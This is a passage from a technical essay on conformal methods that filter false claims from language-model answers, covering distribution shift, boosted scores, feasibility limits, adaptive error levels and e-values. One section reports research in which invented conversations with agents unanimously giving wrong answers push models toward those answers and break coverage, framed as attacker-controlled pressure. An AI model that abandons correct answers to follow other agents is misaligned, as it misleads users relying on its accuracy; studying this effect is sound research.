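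Hore and Barber also prove approximate coverage within a region of prompts. Suppose the region is a ball of radius r in d dimensions, prompts are spread evenly through it, and the random point is at most h away from the new prompt. Coverage in the ball is then at least

1 − α − (1 − (1 − 2h/r)ᵈ).

The loss comes from prompts near the edge of the ball, whose weights can extend beyond it. With h at 1% of the radius, the bound allows a loss of 4 percentage points in two dimensions, 18 in ten and 48 in 32. With the 384 dimensions of Lin and colleagues' embeddings, the bound gives no guarantee. Reducing h shrinks the loss, but fewer calibration prompts then have much weight. The method therefore needs a small number of well-chosen features, such as page views.

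### Covering many shifts at once

The learned threshold from Gibbs and colleagues, which makes a guarantee hold over a chosen function class, also protects against shifts. As before, let Z be 1 if the filtered answer meets the standard and 0 otherwise. For any function f in the class that is never negative, rearranging the guarantee gives

E(f(X) × Z) / E(f(X)) = 1 − α.

The left side is coverage when the deployment mix is the calibration mix reweighted by f. As Gibbs and colleagues point out, the threshold therefore has the target coverage under every shift whose density ratio is in the class. The operator doesn't have to know which of these shifts will happen. Weighting for a single known shift is the special case in which the class contains only that shift's density ratio and its multiples.

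If the class consists of topic indicators, the guarantee covers any change in topic shares, but not a change within a topic, such as a move from famous lighthouses to obscure ones. Cherian and colleagues used a cubic function of page views, so their guarantee requires the density ratio to be a cubic function of page views too. Such a function might roughly describe a gradual move towards less famous people, but not a sudden rush of questions about one obscure person in the news.

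*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that an operator who can't predict the shift may not know which class of shifts to choose. The paper compared methods on corrupted photographs and wildlife images, where the right class was hard to define. It therefore used a very general class, for which Gibbs and colleagues' method only estimates coverage.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to shifts in both prompts and right answers, where the chance of a correct answer to a given prompt may also change. The joint density ratio of prompts and answers must be in the chosen class. The operator therefore has to anticipate how correctness will change, which is harder than anticipating which topics will become popular.

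### When the answers change

Density-ratio weights can't correct for a change in how often the model answers a given prompt correctly. Such a change can occur when an operator installs a new model, alters its instructions or connects it to a different document collection. It can also occur when the facts change, such as when someone new takes office after calibration. If the mix of prompts stays the same, every weight is 1 and weighting leaves the threshold unchanged.

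*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* tests a change in prompts between calibration and deployment. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters first answered multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions on their own, and the researchers used these answers for calibration. The researchers then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

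At a 90% target, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models' supposed peers chose a wrong option. The models often moved probability from the right option to the peers' choice, which pushed the right option below the threshold. When the peers all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In a larger test with six models and seven types of task, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 70%.

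Averaging the four models' probabilities gave 90.1% coverage without peers and 75.7% with them. Coverage fell more on questions where the models were less confident. In the 10% of questions with confidence just above the threshold, it fell from 87% to 47%.

The paper calls this a score-mechanism shift, because the question stays the same while the model's scores for its answers change. It isn't a covariate shift as long as "prompt" means the question. It isn't a model update either, since the models didn't change, but the weights fail to correct for it for the same reason they would fail after an update.

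If "prompt" also includes the conversation, the experiment is a case of covariate shift. The paper argues that weighting still wouldn't work, because an attacker who writes the conversation can change it at any time, so there is no fixed deployment mix to estimate. Weighting also couldn't have worked in this experiment because none of the calibration prompts contained such a conversation, so there was nothing to give more weight to.

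Setting a separate threshold for each model didn't solve the problem either. Coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5 7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, 74% for Mistral 7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. Recalibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage for the averaged models, but their answer sets grew from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1. Recalibrating this way requires knowing in advance what kind of pressure the models will face, and an operator can't count on knowing that when an attacker controls the pressure.

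A model update is easier to handle because the operator knows when it happens and can run the new model on the old calibration prompts. Someone then has to check the new answers, since the old labels apply to claims the new model may not make.

A classifier that compares prompts can detect changes in the mix of prompts but not in the correctness of answers, so the operator has to check some recent answers. At 90% coverage, 50 randomly chosen answers should contain about five failures, give or take two. If coverage has fallen to 74%, they should contain about 13, which is hard to miss. The fall to 82.5% in the opening example would produce about nine, which could still be chance, so the operator would need around 200 answers to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

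## What does equal coverage cost in deleted text?

A filter that reaches the same coverage on every topic usually deletes more text from some topics than from others. On each topic, its threshold must be high enough to remove every false claim from most answers. That threshold depends on how many false claims the model makes and how well the confidence scores separate them from true ones.

This invented example has a 90% target and three topics, each with plenty of calibration answers. On every topic, the scores of true claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

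| Topic | False claims per answer | Scores of false claims | Threshold | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 1 | Evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Castles | 3 | Evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Lighthouses | 1 | Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 10% |

All three topics have 90% coverage, but little of an answer about lighthouses remains after deletion. Tripling the number of errors lowers the share of true claims kept by 3 percentage points, while using scores that don't separate true claims from false ones lowers it by 45.

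### Which topics lose the most text

Real confidence scores are closer to the lighthouse case than an operator would like. Rubashevskii and colleagues measured how well six scoring functions pick out false claims. A perfect function would get 1, and a random one would get the share of claims that are false. The best function got 0.36 on Mistral 7B's answers, where a random one would get 0.19, and 0.24 on Gemma 3 12B's, where a random one would get 0.14.

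Their filters therefore delete most of every answer, even at an 80% target. Mistral's answers averaged about 24 claims, and the filter kept fewer than four. It removed roughly 94% of the false claims, but also about 82% of the true ones.

The table shows the share of claims removed in each category at the 80% target. "Rescaled" is Rubashevskii and colleagues' method, which divides each answer's scores by a quantile predicted from the prompt.

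| Category | Mistral: single threshold | Mistral: rescaled | Gemma: single threshold | Gemma: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 90.1% | 92.1% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Landmarks | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Events | 81.5% | 83.8% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Books | 85.2% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| Cities | 82.5% | 83.3% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Inventions | 87.5% | 83.2% | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Biographies | 82.5% | 81.5% | 79.7% | 82.6% |
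| Movies | 83.9% | 80.5% | 85.1% | 80.6% |
| Average | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Evening out coverage added almost no deletions overall. Rescaling deleted more text in categories where the single threshold had given too little coverage, such as landmarks for Mistral and artworks for Gemma, and less in categories where coverage had exceeded the target. Separate thresholds for each category gave nearly the same averages, 84.1% for Mistral and 82.3% for Gemma.

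The deletions are concentrated in particular topics. With rescaling, Mistral's answers about artworks kept 8% of their claims and its answers about movies kept 19%. The amount deleted is also a poor guide to safety. Under the single threshold, Mistral's answers about artworks lost more text than those in any other category, but their coverage was only 75%.

When Cherian and colleagues equalized coverage across biographies with different numbers of page views, their filter also deleted more from those of little-known people. Noh and colleagues used group thresholds, which kept 58% of claims in high-risk medical answers, compared with 70% in low-risk ones.

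An operator who wants to return more text on the worst topics can improve the scores or, as the next section explains, promise less.

### Learning better scores

Cherian and colleagues improve the scores with a method called conditional boosting. They combine several confidence scores into one, weighting them so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible.

The medical experiment used four scores. Mohri and Hashimoto had already used two of them, the frequency score and the model's stated confidence. The other two were the claim's position in the answer and the probability that the model assigns to the single letter "T" when it has to mark the claim true or false.

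The procedure starts with arbitrary weights and repeats these steps on data kept apart from the calibration set:

1. Split the answers at random into two parts and compute every claim's combined score with the current weights.
2. Fit the learned threshold on the first part, using the same features of the prompt and response that the final filter will use.
3. Apply the threshold to the second part and count the claims that survive.
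4. Work out how a small change in each weight would alter that count, and adjust the weights to raise it.

The last step needs two tricks. First, Cherian and colleagues replace each claim's kept-or-deleted value with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, because the number of kept claims jumps when a claim crosses the threshold and is otherwise flat.

The threshold also moves when the weights change, because it depends on the scores of the calibration answers. With d features, the fitted function normally passes exactly through d of the conformity scores, which determine it completely. If the change in the weights is small enough, the function still passes through the scores of the same d answers, so the change in the threshold follows from the changes in those d scores, which are easy to compute.

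Suppose there is only one threshold, so that a single false claim sets it. That claim has a frequency score of 0.8 and a stated confidence of 0.6. A true claim in another answer has a frequency score of 0.6 and a stated confidence of 0.9. If frequency has weight θ and stated confidence has weight 1 − θ, then

threshold = 0.6 + 0.2θ
score of the true claim = 0.9 − 0.3θ.

With frequency alone (θ = 1), the true claim scores 0.6 against a threshold of 0.8, so the filter deletes it. With equal weights, it scores 0.75 against a threshold of 0.70, so the filter keeps it. Lowering θ both raises the true claim's score and lowers the threshold. Optimising θ with the threshold held fixed would leave out the second effect.

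In the experiments, Cherian and colleagues left the trial score out of the fit while choosing weights, because including it would have required a separate calculation for every answer at every step. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because they froze the weights before calibrating on fresh data.

### The medical experiment

Cherian and colleagues tested boosting on MedLFQA, a benchmark that combines four collections of health questions: HealthSearchQA (3,047 questions), K-QA (1,077), MedicationQA (627) and LiveQA (100). They removed some prompts unrelated to health. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer the questions, GPT-4o to split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo again to check whether the benchmark's reference answer supported each claim.

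At a 90% target with no unsupported claims allowed, the filter deleted an average of 76% of claims with the frequency score alone and 61% with the boosted combination.

That comparison changes two things, since the boosted version uses three extra scores as well as learned weights. In a second comparison, the baseline was an equally weighted mixture of scores. Boosting still improved retention substantially, so the learned weights themselves help. The paper gives this result only as a chart.

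The labels probably overstate the need for deletion, because a true claim missing from the reference answer can count as unsupported and raise the threshold.

Rubashevskii and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to boosting. In their eight categories, Cherian and colleagues' method removed 85.8% of claims for Mistral and 88.6% for Gemma, more than separate thresholds did. For Gemma, it kept 11.4% of claims, compared with 17.7% for separate thresholds. Some of the extra deletion raised coverage to about two points above the target. Rubashevskii and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own, and may have tuned the rival less. Still, boosting doesn't reliably save text.

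Boosting's objective adds up retained claims over all answers, so a topic with few prompts barely affects the total. The learned threshold protects coverage on that topic but not retention, so the chosen weights could keep much more text on common topics and less on a rare one.

### Why boosting with a single threshold can hurt hard cases

An operator could also choose the weights while requiring only marginal coverage. This limits the overall failure rate but lets the optimiser concentrate failures wherever they prevent the most deletion.

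Cherian and colleagues show this in a simulation with numerical predictions, where shorter intervals correspond to keeping more text. One feature, x, ranges from 1 to 10, and the outcome's standard deviation is x³. A 90% interval has to be about 26 units long at x = 2 and about 3,290 at x = 10. Widening the intervals for easy cases adds very little length, while narrowing them for the hardest cases removes thousands of units.

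ConfTr, an earlier method that optimises under a marginal constraint, produced some shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the outcome varied most. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target across the whole range of x.

If a claim filter's scores work badly on a rare topic, deleting nearly everything on that topic would meet the coverage target but lose text. Weights that let confident errors through on that topic could keep more text overall, as long as higher coverage on common topics compensated. Conditional boosting prevents this only for topics that its features describe.

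### When no sampled answer is correct

A claim filter can always meet its coverage target by deleting every claim, but a method that returns a set of sampled answers fails whenever all the samples are wrong, even if it returns every one.

In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate that remains even when the method returns every sample. They call it the minimum risk level. For n calibration questions, the formula is

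α_min = (number of questions with no correct sample) / (n + 1).

If 240 of 2,000 calibration questions have no correct sample, α_min is 12%. A 90% target is then out of reach, while an 85% target is feasible. For feasible targets, the method finds the strictest confidence threshold at which

(number of calibration questions whose set has no correct answer + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Li and colleagues tested this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six question-answering datasets. They used 4,000 questions from each dataset and 20 samples per question. Coverage usually fell short of the target when α was below the minimum risk level and was close to the target or above it otherwise.

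According to the theorem, any α at or above α_min is achievable. But the threshold rule has an extra "+1" that α_min lacks, so a threshold is certain to exist only if α is at least α_min + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration questions. The difference is about 0.05 percentage points with 2,000 calibration questions, but over 3 points with 30 questions on a rare topic.

A small calibration set can also pass the feasibility check by luck. Suppose the model has no correct sample for 15% of questions on a topic, and the operator wants 90% coverage. With 30 calibration questions, a threshold exists if at most two of them lack a correct sample, which happens about 15% of the time. The operator would then promise 90% on a topic where coverage can't exceed 85%.

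The minimum risk level is an average over all questions, so a coverage target can be feasible overall but impossible for one group. Suppose 7.5% of questions are hard, and 24% of the hard questions and 5% of the rest have no correct sample. The overall minimum is then 6.4%, so a 90% target looks feasible, but coverage on hard questions can't go above 76%. Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), Ye and colleagues' learned cutoff, probably reached such a limit on hard TriviaQA questions. An operator who promises coverage by group should therefore compute the minimum risk level for each group.

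Drawing more samples lowers the minimum, but Li and colleagues found that the gains shrink as the number of samples grows. This is probably because the first few samples settle the easier questions, and the remaining questions need many more. If each sample independently has a 20% chance of being correct, all 20 samples are wrong only about 1% of the time. If the chance is 2%, all 20 are wrong 67% of the time, and with 100 samples, all are still wrong 13% of the time.

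The minimum risk level also depends on how answers are graded, and a stricter cutoff raises it. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if a language model rated its similarity to the reference answer at least 0.7, and they repeated the tests with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.6. A lenient cutoff may accept an answer that matches the reference except for a wrong year, so a feasible target doesn't guarantee that the answers are right.

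### Can conditional thresholds return fewer answers?

Ye and colleagues claim that adapting the cutoff to each question can make coverage more even and sets smaller on average. Their argument compares coverage u with C(u), the share of sampled answers that the method accepts for questions of a given difficulty when it sets the cutoff for coverage u.

Evening out coverage saves answers on easy questions, which a single cutoff covers more often than necessary, and adds them on hard ones. Ye and colleagues prove that the total can't rise if harder questions have lower coverage at any fixed cutoff and two further conditions hold:

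- Each additional point of coverage costs at least as much as the one before it.
- At every level of coverage, an additional point costs no more on hard questions than on easy ones.

The last assumption is very restrictive, though they call their assumptions mild. If losses vary continuously, the method accepts nothing at zero coverage and everything at 100% coverage, where the cutoff is at its maximum. The cost curves for easy and hard questions therefore start and end at the same points. If the hard curve is never steeper than the easy one, the two must be identical, so a hard question would need no more answers than an easy one for the same coverage.

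The proof uses that condition only at the target. Suppose C(u), the share of samples accepted at coverage u, is u⁴ for easy questions and u² for hard ones, with equal numbers of each. At a 90% target, a single cutoff might give 95% coverage on easy questions and 85% on hard ones, which requires accepting 76.9% of samples. An adaptive cutoff that gives both groups 90% coverage requires only 73.3%. At a 60% target, with coverage of 65% and 55%, the single cutoff accepts 24.1% of samples, and the adaptive cutoff accepts slightly more, 24.5%.

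Ye and colleagues' simulation shows the same reversal. The table gives the average number of answers returned. Its figures for the real datasets are for the full version of CFC, because the truncated version also lowers coverage.

| Data and target | Single threshold | CFC |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 90% | 16.71 | 15.53 |
| Simulation, 85% | 12.11 | 12.42 |
| Simulation, 60% | 4.06 | 5.58 |
| GSM8K, 95% | 4.73 | 4.08 |
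| GSM8K, 90% | 4.36 | 2.23 |
| Photo captions, 97% | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| TriviaQA, 75% | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the simulation, CFC returned fewer answers only at the 90% target, the strictest of the eight that Ye and colleagues tried. On TriviaQA, it returned more at all three targets shown. The smaller TriviaQA sets they highlight come from truncation, which cut the average to 1.21 answers at the 80% target but also lowered coverage. A small average can also include empty sets, and an average below 1 means that some questions got no answer.

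The large reduction on GSM8K is relative to a wasteful baseline. At the 90% target, returning only the top-ranked answer gave higher overall coverage than CFC and about the same coverage in the worst fifth of questions, with fewer than half as many answers.

The TriviaQA results are better evidence that the extra answers are worth having. At the 80% target, the rule that returns a fixed number of top-ranked answers averaged 1.75 answers per question and covered 69.7% of the hard group. CFC averaged 1.69 answers and covered 76.3%, although its overall coverage was two points lower.

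## Can the promised error rate vary from prompt to prompt?

An operator can keep more text on hard questions by offering a weaker guarantee for them. Cherian and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered that adults aged 50 and older should get two doses, two to six months apart, once in their lifetime, and should ask a healthcare provider for advice. A filter with a 90% guarantee deleted nearly the whole answer, while one with a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it.

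The lower guarantee doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second filter also used better confidence scores. A 63% guarantee is weak, since it allows more than a third of such answers to contain a false claim.

### Choosing the level after seeing the answer

The ordinary guarantee holds only if the error level is fixed in advance, so we can't get such a result by running an ordinary filter at several levels and picking the one that gives the most useful output. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, describe a physician who gets seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage and three at 98%. Most physicians would choose the three, but the level would then depend on the data, and the 98% guarantee would no longer hold.

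Choosing the threshold separately for each answer can go wrong, as in this invented example. Out of 100 answers, 10 still contain a false claim at a threshold of 0.8 and 40 do at 0.5, so the thresholds give 90% and 60% coverage. For each answer, the operator uses 0.8 if that keeps at least 70% of the claims, and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose 30 answers meet this condition, so the operator uses 0.8 for them and 0.5 for the other 70.

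The 10 failures at 0.8 are probably all among those 30, because an answer that loses most of its claims rarely has a false one left. Coverage on the answers with a 90% promise is then 20 out of 30, or 67%. If the other 30 failures at 0.5 are all among the remaining 70 answers, coverage on those is 57% instead of the promised 60%. Overall coverage is 60%, although the promises average 69%. The 90% figure was correct for the full set of 100 answers at 0.8, but many of the successes were nearly empty answers, and the operator's rule gave those a different threshold.

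A user can make the same mistake without changing the output. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a five-step solution to a puzzle about two people's ages. If the filter keeps the same two steps at error levels of 10% and 1%, the user will want to report 1%, but would then be choosing the level after seeing the data.

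*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposes a guarantee that holds for all levels at once, using a confidence band around the distribution of the scores. With 1,000 calibration answers, a standard band extends about 4 percentage points on each side at 95% confidence. An operator could inspect the calibration results, choose one level for all prompts and subtract 4 points from the promised coverage. But this correction doesn't work if the choice of level depends on the new answer. In the invented example, the promises failed even though both thresholds had exactly the intended coverage.

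### Calibrating with a level function

Cherian and colleagues' solution, level-adaptive conformal prediction, fixes a rule for choosing the level before calibration. This rule is a level function, α(x), which assigns each prompt its own error level. The method has four steps:

1. Learn the level function on data kept apart from the calibration set.
2. Fit a threshold to the calibration answers and a trial score by quantile regression, using each prompt's own error level in its pinball loss.
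3. Filter the new answer at the highest trial score that passes.
4. Report the promised coverage, 1 − α(x), with the filtered answer.

The pinball loss makes the threshold depend on the error rate promised for each prompt. When that rate is 0.1, the loss penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. When the rate is 0.4, the penalty is only one and a half times as heavy.

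As before, let Z be 1 if the filtered answer meets the standard and 0 otherwise. Cherian and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states that, for the randomised version of the cutoff,

E( f(X) × (Z − (1 − α(X))) ) = 0 for every f in the function class.

The guarantee is the same as for a fixed level, except that α now depends on the prompt. The proof is also nearly the same. The regression's dual problem still gives each prompt a number η, which now lies between −α(x) and 1 − α(x). The new prompt's coverage is its promised coverage minus η, and η still averages zero under every weighting in the class.

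If the class contains an indicator for each combination of a group G and a range of promised coverage I, the theorem becomes

P(the answer meets the standard | promise in I, prompt in G) = average promise for such prompts.

(The paper's introduction has the average error level on the right-hand side, but the theorem requires one minus that level.) For example, if medication questions with promises between 70% and 75% have an average promise of 72%, then 72% of their filtered answers meet the standard, on average over calibration sets.

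Such a class can get large. Ten groups and eight ranges make 80 combinations, and the medical experiment's 2,354 calibration answers would average about 29 per combination. Cherian and colleagues warn that a large class can slow the computation and reduce retention.

The level can depend on the model's response as well as the prompt, but the function that sets it can't depend on the calibration answers. Dhillon and colleagues say that Cherian and colleagues' levels must be independent of the scores, but the theorem requires less than that. In the medical experiment, one feature used to predict the level was the average confidence score of the response's claims.

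Because the method compares an answer with others that received similar promises, it works where the operator's rule failed. In the invented example, it would raise the threshold for the 30 answers promised 90% until only about three failed. Some of those answers would then keep less than 70% of their claims. The theorem guarantees the reported coverage, but not the amount of text the operator hoped to keep.

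### Why the function class must include the level

Suppose an operator promises 90% coverage on questions about drug doses and 60% on casual health questions, and receives equal numbers of each. If the function class contains only constants, the theorem guarantees only that overall coverage equals the average promise, 75%.

The fitted threshold is then the same for every prompt, so the promises affect the filter only through their average. If the model makes confident mistakes more often on dose questions, coverage could be 60% on those and 90% on the casual ones. The operator promised the reverse, but the average is still 75%.

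Adding the level itself as a feature fixes this example, because with two levels there is only one way to satisfy both equations. With three levels, it may not be enough. Suppose equal numbers of prompts have promises of 60%, 75% and 90%, with actual coverage of 65%, 65% and 95%. The errors are +5, −10 and +5 points, which cancel both on average and when weighted by the promise:

5 × 60 − 10 × 75 + 5 × 90 = 0.

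A separate indicator for each range of promises rules this out.

Cherian and colleagues show the problem in a simulation with 1,000 calibration examples, where the promised coverage level varied with a feature unrelated to the outcome. When the function class contained only constants, actual coverage was unrelated to the promised level. When the promised level was added as a feature, actual coverage approximately matched it.

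A well-chosen class also helps when the mix of prompts changes. If more users start asking hard questions, coverage falls, but the average promised coverage falls by the same amount, as long as the density ratio of the shift is in the class.

### Setting levels to keep most of the text

In the experiment on MedLFQA, the health questions described in the previous section, Cherian and colleagues chose error levels that would keep at least 70% of each answer's claims. They calibrated the filter at 50 evenly spaced error levels, using 720 of the 1,421 questions reserved for learning.

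They then tried every error level on the remaining questions and recorded, for each question, the lowest level at and above which at least 70% of the claims survived. For example, a question might need an error level of 0.3 because any lower level would remove more than 30% of its claims. They used quantile regression on features of the prompt and response to predict a level high enough for about 85% of similar questions.

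Finally, they limited the error levels to between 0.1 and 0.5. Questions that could have had a promise above 90% got 90%, and those that needed one below 50% got 50%. The upper limit keeps the promise from becoming meaningless, but answers to the hardest questions may lose more text than intended.

Promised coverage ranged from 50% to 85%, and actual coverage closely matched it. In each source collection, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. With a fixed 90% target, the filter had kept 39% of claims on average, even with boosted scores. When Cherian and colleagues combined boosting with adaptive levels, boosting raised the promised coverage for the same amount of retained text.

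The close match between promised and actual coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the method used the same ranges of promises that the researchers later tested. Its function class had indicators for each source and each range, but not for their combinations. Coverage could therefore be too low on, say, MedicationQA questions with promises between 70% and 75%, if it was too high on other MedicationQA questions and on questions from other sources in that range.

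The standard in the biography experiment again allowed up to three false claims, and the goal was to keep 80% of the text. The level function depended on page views and was meant to meet this goal for about three quarters of the biographies. (One caption gives a quarter, which wouldn't fit the stated aim of meeting the goal for most answers.) Actual coverage again closely matched the promised levels, this time in ranges only 2.5 points wide.

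When no false claims were allowed, the method rarely promised more than a 50% chance of success. An operator using adaptive levels can therefore make an answer look more dependable either by improving the scores or by loosening the definition of success.

### Levels chosen afterwards with e-values

Some users will want to choose a level by hand after reading the answer. E-values allow this, but with a weaker guarantee. An e-value is a random quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1. So it reaches 10 at most 10% of the time, and in general it reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

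Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) apply this to prediction sets in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*. A higher score means a worse fit. They divide the right answer's score by the average of all n + 1 scores, including its own. If the examples are exchangeable, this ratio averages 1, so it is an e-value. The prediction set contains every candidate whose ratio is below 1/α.

Now let someone choose the level α̃ after seeing the data. The guarantee is

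E( M / α̃ ) ≤ 1,

where M is 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise. To see why, consider what happens when the set misses. The right answer's ratio must then be at least 1/α̃, so M/α̃ is no larger than the e-value. When the set doesn't miss, M/α̃ is zero. Either way, M/α̃ never exceeds the e-value, which averages at most 1.

If the level is fixed, this is the ordinary guarantee. If it varies, the inequality limits only an average in which each failure is divided by its permitted rate. Suppose half of the answers have a 90% promise and half have a 60% promise, so the average permitted failure rate is 25%. All three rows of this table satisfy the guarantee exactly.

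| Failures with a 90% promise | Failures with a 60% promise | Average of M/α̃ | Overall failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 40% |

In the second row, answers with a 90% promise fail twice as often as permitted. In the third, the overall failure rate is well above the average permitted rate. Gauthier and colleagues give a bound on overall coverage, 1 − E(α̃), but it is approximate and works when the chosen levels stay close to their average.

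Rare prompts get little protection. If only 5% of answers have a 90% promise, the guarantee still allows all of them to fail, as an ordinary marginal guarantee would.

*Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) uses e-values to fix the maximum size of the output and then set the error level to fit. A doctor could ask for at most three diagnoses and get the lowest error level that allows it. The method estimates the average level by treating each calibration example in turn as if it were new. The same researchers had already tested limits of three and five labels on images of handwritten characters, with 62 possible labels. Coverage was at least one minus the average level, as the approximation predicts.

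*Adaptive Coverage Policies* instead trains a neural network to choose each level, balancing small sets against high coverage. Unlike Cherian and colleagues' method, it needs no separate data for this. (The paper describes Cherian and colleagues' level function as a neural network too, but their experiments used quantile regression.)

### E-values for language models

Dhillon and colleagues apply e-values to answers from language models. They split an answer into steps and score each partial answer, meaning the first step, the first two steps and so on. Let f be a measure of how likely the partial answer is to be correct, and let fᵢ* be the highest value of f among the incorrect partial answers to calibration prompt i, or 0 if there are none. The e-score is

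(f + f₁* + … + fₙ*) / ((n + 1) × f).

Lower e-scores are better, and a user can treat the score as an error level. Suppose there are nine calibration prompts and their fᵢ* values add up to 2. A partial answer with f = 19 has an e-score of 21/190, or about 0.11. With f = 4 the e-score is 0.15, and with f = 1 it is 0.30. The user could keep either the longest partial answer that scores below some limit or the whole answer, and report its score.

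Ordinary conformal scores depend only on ranks, which makes them unsafe for this use. Suppose there are 999 calibration prompts, every prompt has an incorrect answer and no scores tie. A user who always picked the worst possible level would get an average M/α̃ of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5,

instead of at most 1. Few users would choose that badly, but Dhillon and colleagues found that rank-based scores broke the limit in ordinary use as well.

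One test used ProcessBench, a set of mathematics problems with solutions from 12 open models, in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. Another used UltraFeedback, a set of model responses that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Over 100 random splits, the e-scores kept the average of M/α̃ at or below 1, while the rank-based scores met that limit only when they excluded every response. The average failure rate was also about equal to or below the average chosen level with e-scores, but above it with rank-based scores.

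E-scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones any better than rank-based scores do, because both put answers in the same order. E-scores are more conservative, so they can retain less text at a fixed error level. With many calibration prompts, the e-score is roughly the average fᵢ* divided by f. If f is a probability p and the average fᵢ* is 0.3, even an answer with p = 1 gets a score of about 0.3, which is too high for a 90% guarantee. Using the odds, p/(1 − p), as f removes this limit. Dhillon and colleagues average e-values from three such versions of f.

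An operator who can specify a rule in advance, such as "keep 70% of the claims", is better off with a level function. It gives the promised coverage within each range of levels and each group in the class, while the e-value guarantee holds only on average over all prompts. E-values are useful when people choose levels by hand, or when nobody can specify the rule before seeing the answers.

### Do hard questions just get weaker promises?

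A critic could object that adaptive levels don't solve the problem, because people who ask hard questions still get less reliable answers than everyone else, as they did with a single threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues keep the same error level for every prompt and let the filter delete more text where necessary. So do Noh and colleagues, who accept stricter thresholds and lower retention in small groups as a result.

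The objection is partly right, because a weaker promise changes the answer itself as well as the stated probability. The method sets the threshold so that coverage equals the promise. When the promise is 50%, the filter lets through enough false claims that about half of these answers fail, even if a stricter filter could have removed those claims.

The promised coverage can also be very low. In Cherian and colleagues' simulation with numerical predictions, the outcome's standard deviation was x³, and they chose coverage levels to keep intervals below 500 units. An interval that long can cover about 95% of outcomes at x = 5, but only 20% at x = 10. The reported levels closely tracked the true coverage, so users could see where it was low, which they couldn't have done with a single threshold.

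Whether the extra text is worth the lower coverage depends on the topic. The table continues the previous section's invented example, in which answers about castles contain more false claims on average than answers about films, and the scores for lighthouses don't separate true claims from false ones.

| Topic | True claims kept at 90% coverage | Coverage if 70% of true claims stay | True claims kept at 50% coverage |
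|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| Castles | 52% | 22% | 60% |
| Lighthouses | 10% | 30% | 50% |

For lighthouses, lowering coverage from 90% to 50% takes the answer from almost empty to keeping half of its true claims. For castles, the same reduction raises the share of true claims kept by only 8 percentage points. A level function that aims for 70% retention would give both topics the lowest permitted coverage, although this makes little sense for castles. An operator could avoid this by comparing how much text each topic would gain before lowering its coverage.

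The operator can also make the promise stricter where mistakes are dangerous, as Cherian and colleagues suggest. A question about a rare disease may be both hard and dangerous to get wrong, so a rule based on harm would strengthen the promise where a rule based on retention would weaken it. The paper's experiments on language models used only retention, so they don't show how much text would be kept under a rule based on harm.

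## What does the guarantee mean for one user's query?

Each guarantee described so far is an average over many questions and answers, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is free of errors. Suppose a man asks a health service's chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. The filter deletes two of the answer's five claims, and a label beside the other three reads "90% guaranteed". He will probably take this to mean that his answer has a 90% chance of being free of errors, which none of these methods supports.

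### What the operator can truthfully say

The table gives the strongest correct sentence for each method at a 90% target.

| Method | Strongest correct sentence | Prompts in the average | Random cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Coverage is at least 90% on our users' questions. | The whole mix | No |
| Group thresholds | Coverage is at least 90% on questions about medicines. | One named group | Only in some versions, such as MACI |
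| Function class | Coverage is at least 90% under every non-negative weighting in our class, such as one proportional to question length. | The whole mix, reweighted | In the exact version |
| Weighted calibration | Coverage is at least 90% on this month's questions, if we know how the mix has changed. | The deployment mix | No |
| Adaptive levels | Among medicine questions with a promise of 70% to 75%, coverage equals the average promise. | One group and range of promises | Yes |

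The sentence for adaptive levels requires a function class with an indicator for that combination of group and range.

All five sentences also average over the calibration sets the operator could have drawn and the responses the model could have written. But the operator has only one calibration set, and the man has only one response. The model might make different claims if he asked again or reworded the question. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that questions with the same meaning can get different prediction sets even when marginal coverage holds.

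A random cutoff adds another average. The operator can see which cutoff the man's answer got, but the promised rate ignores it.

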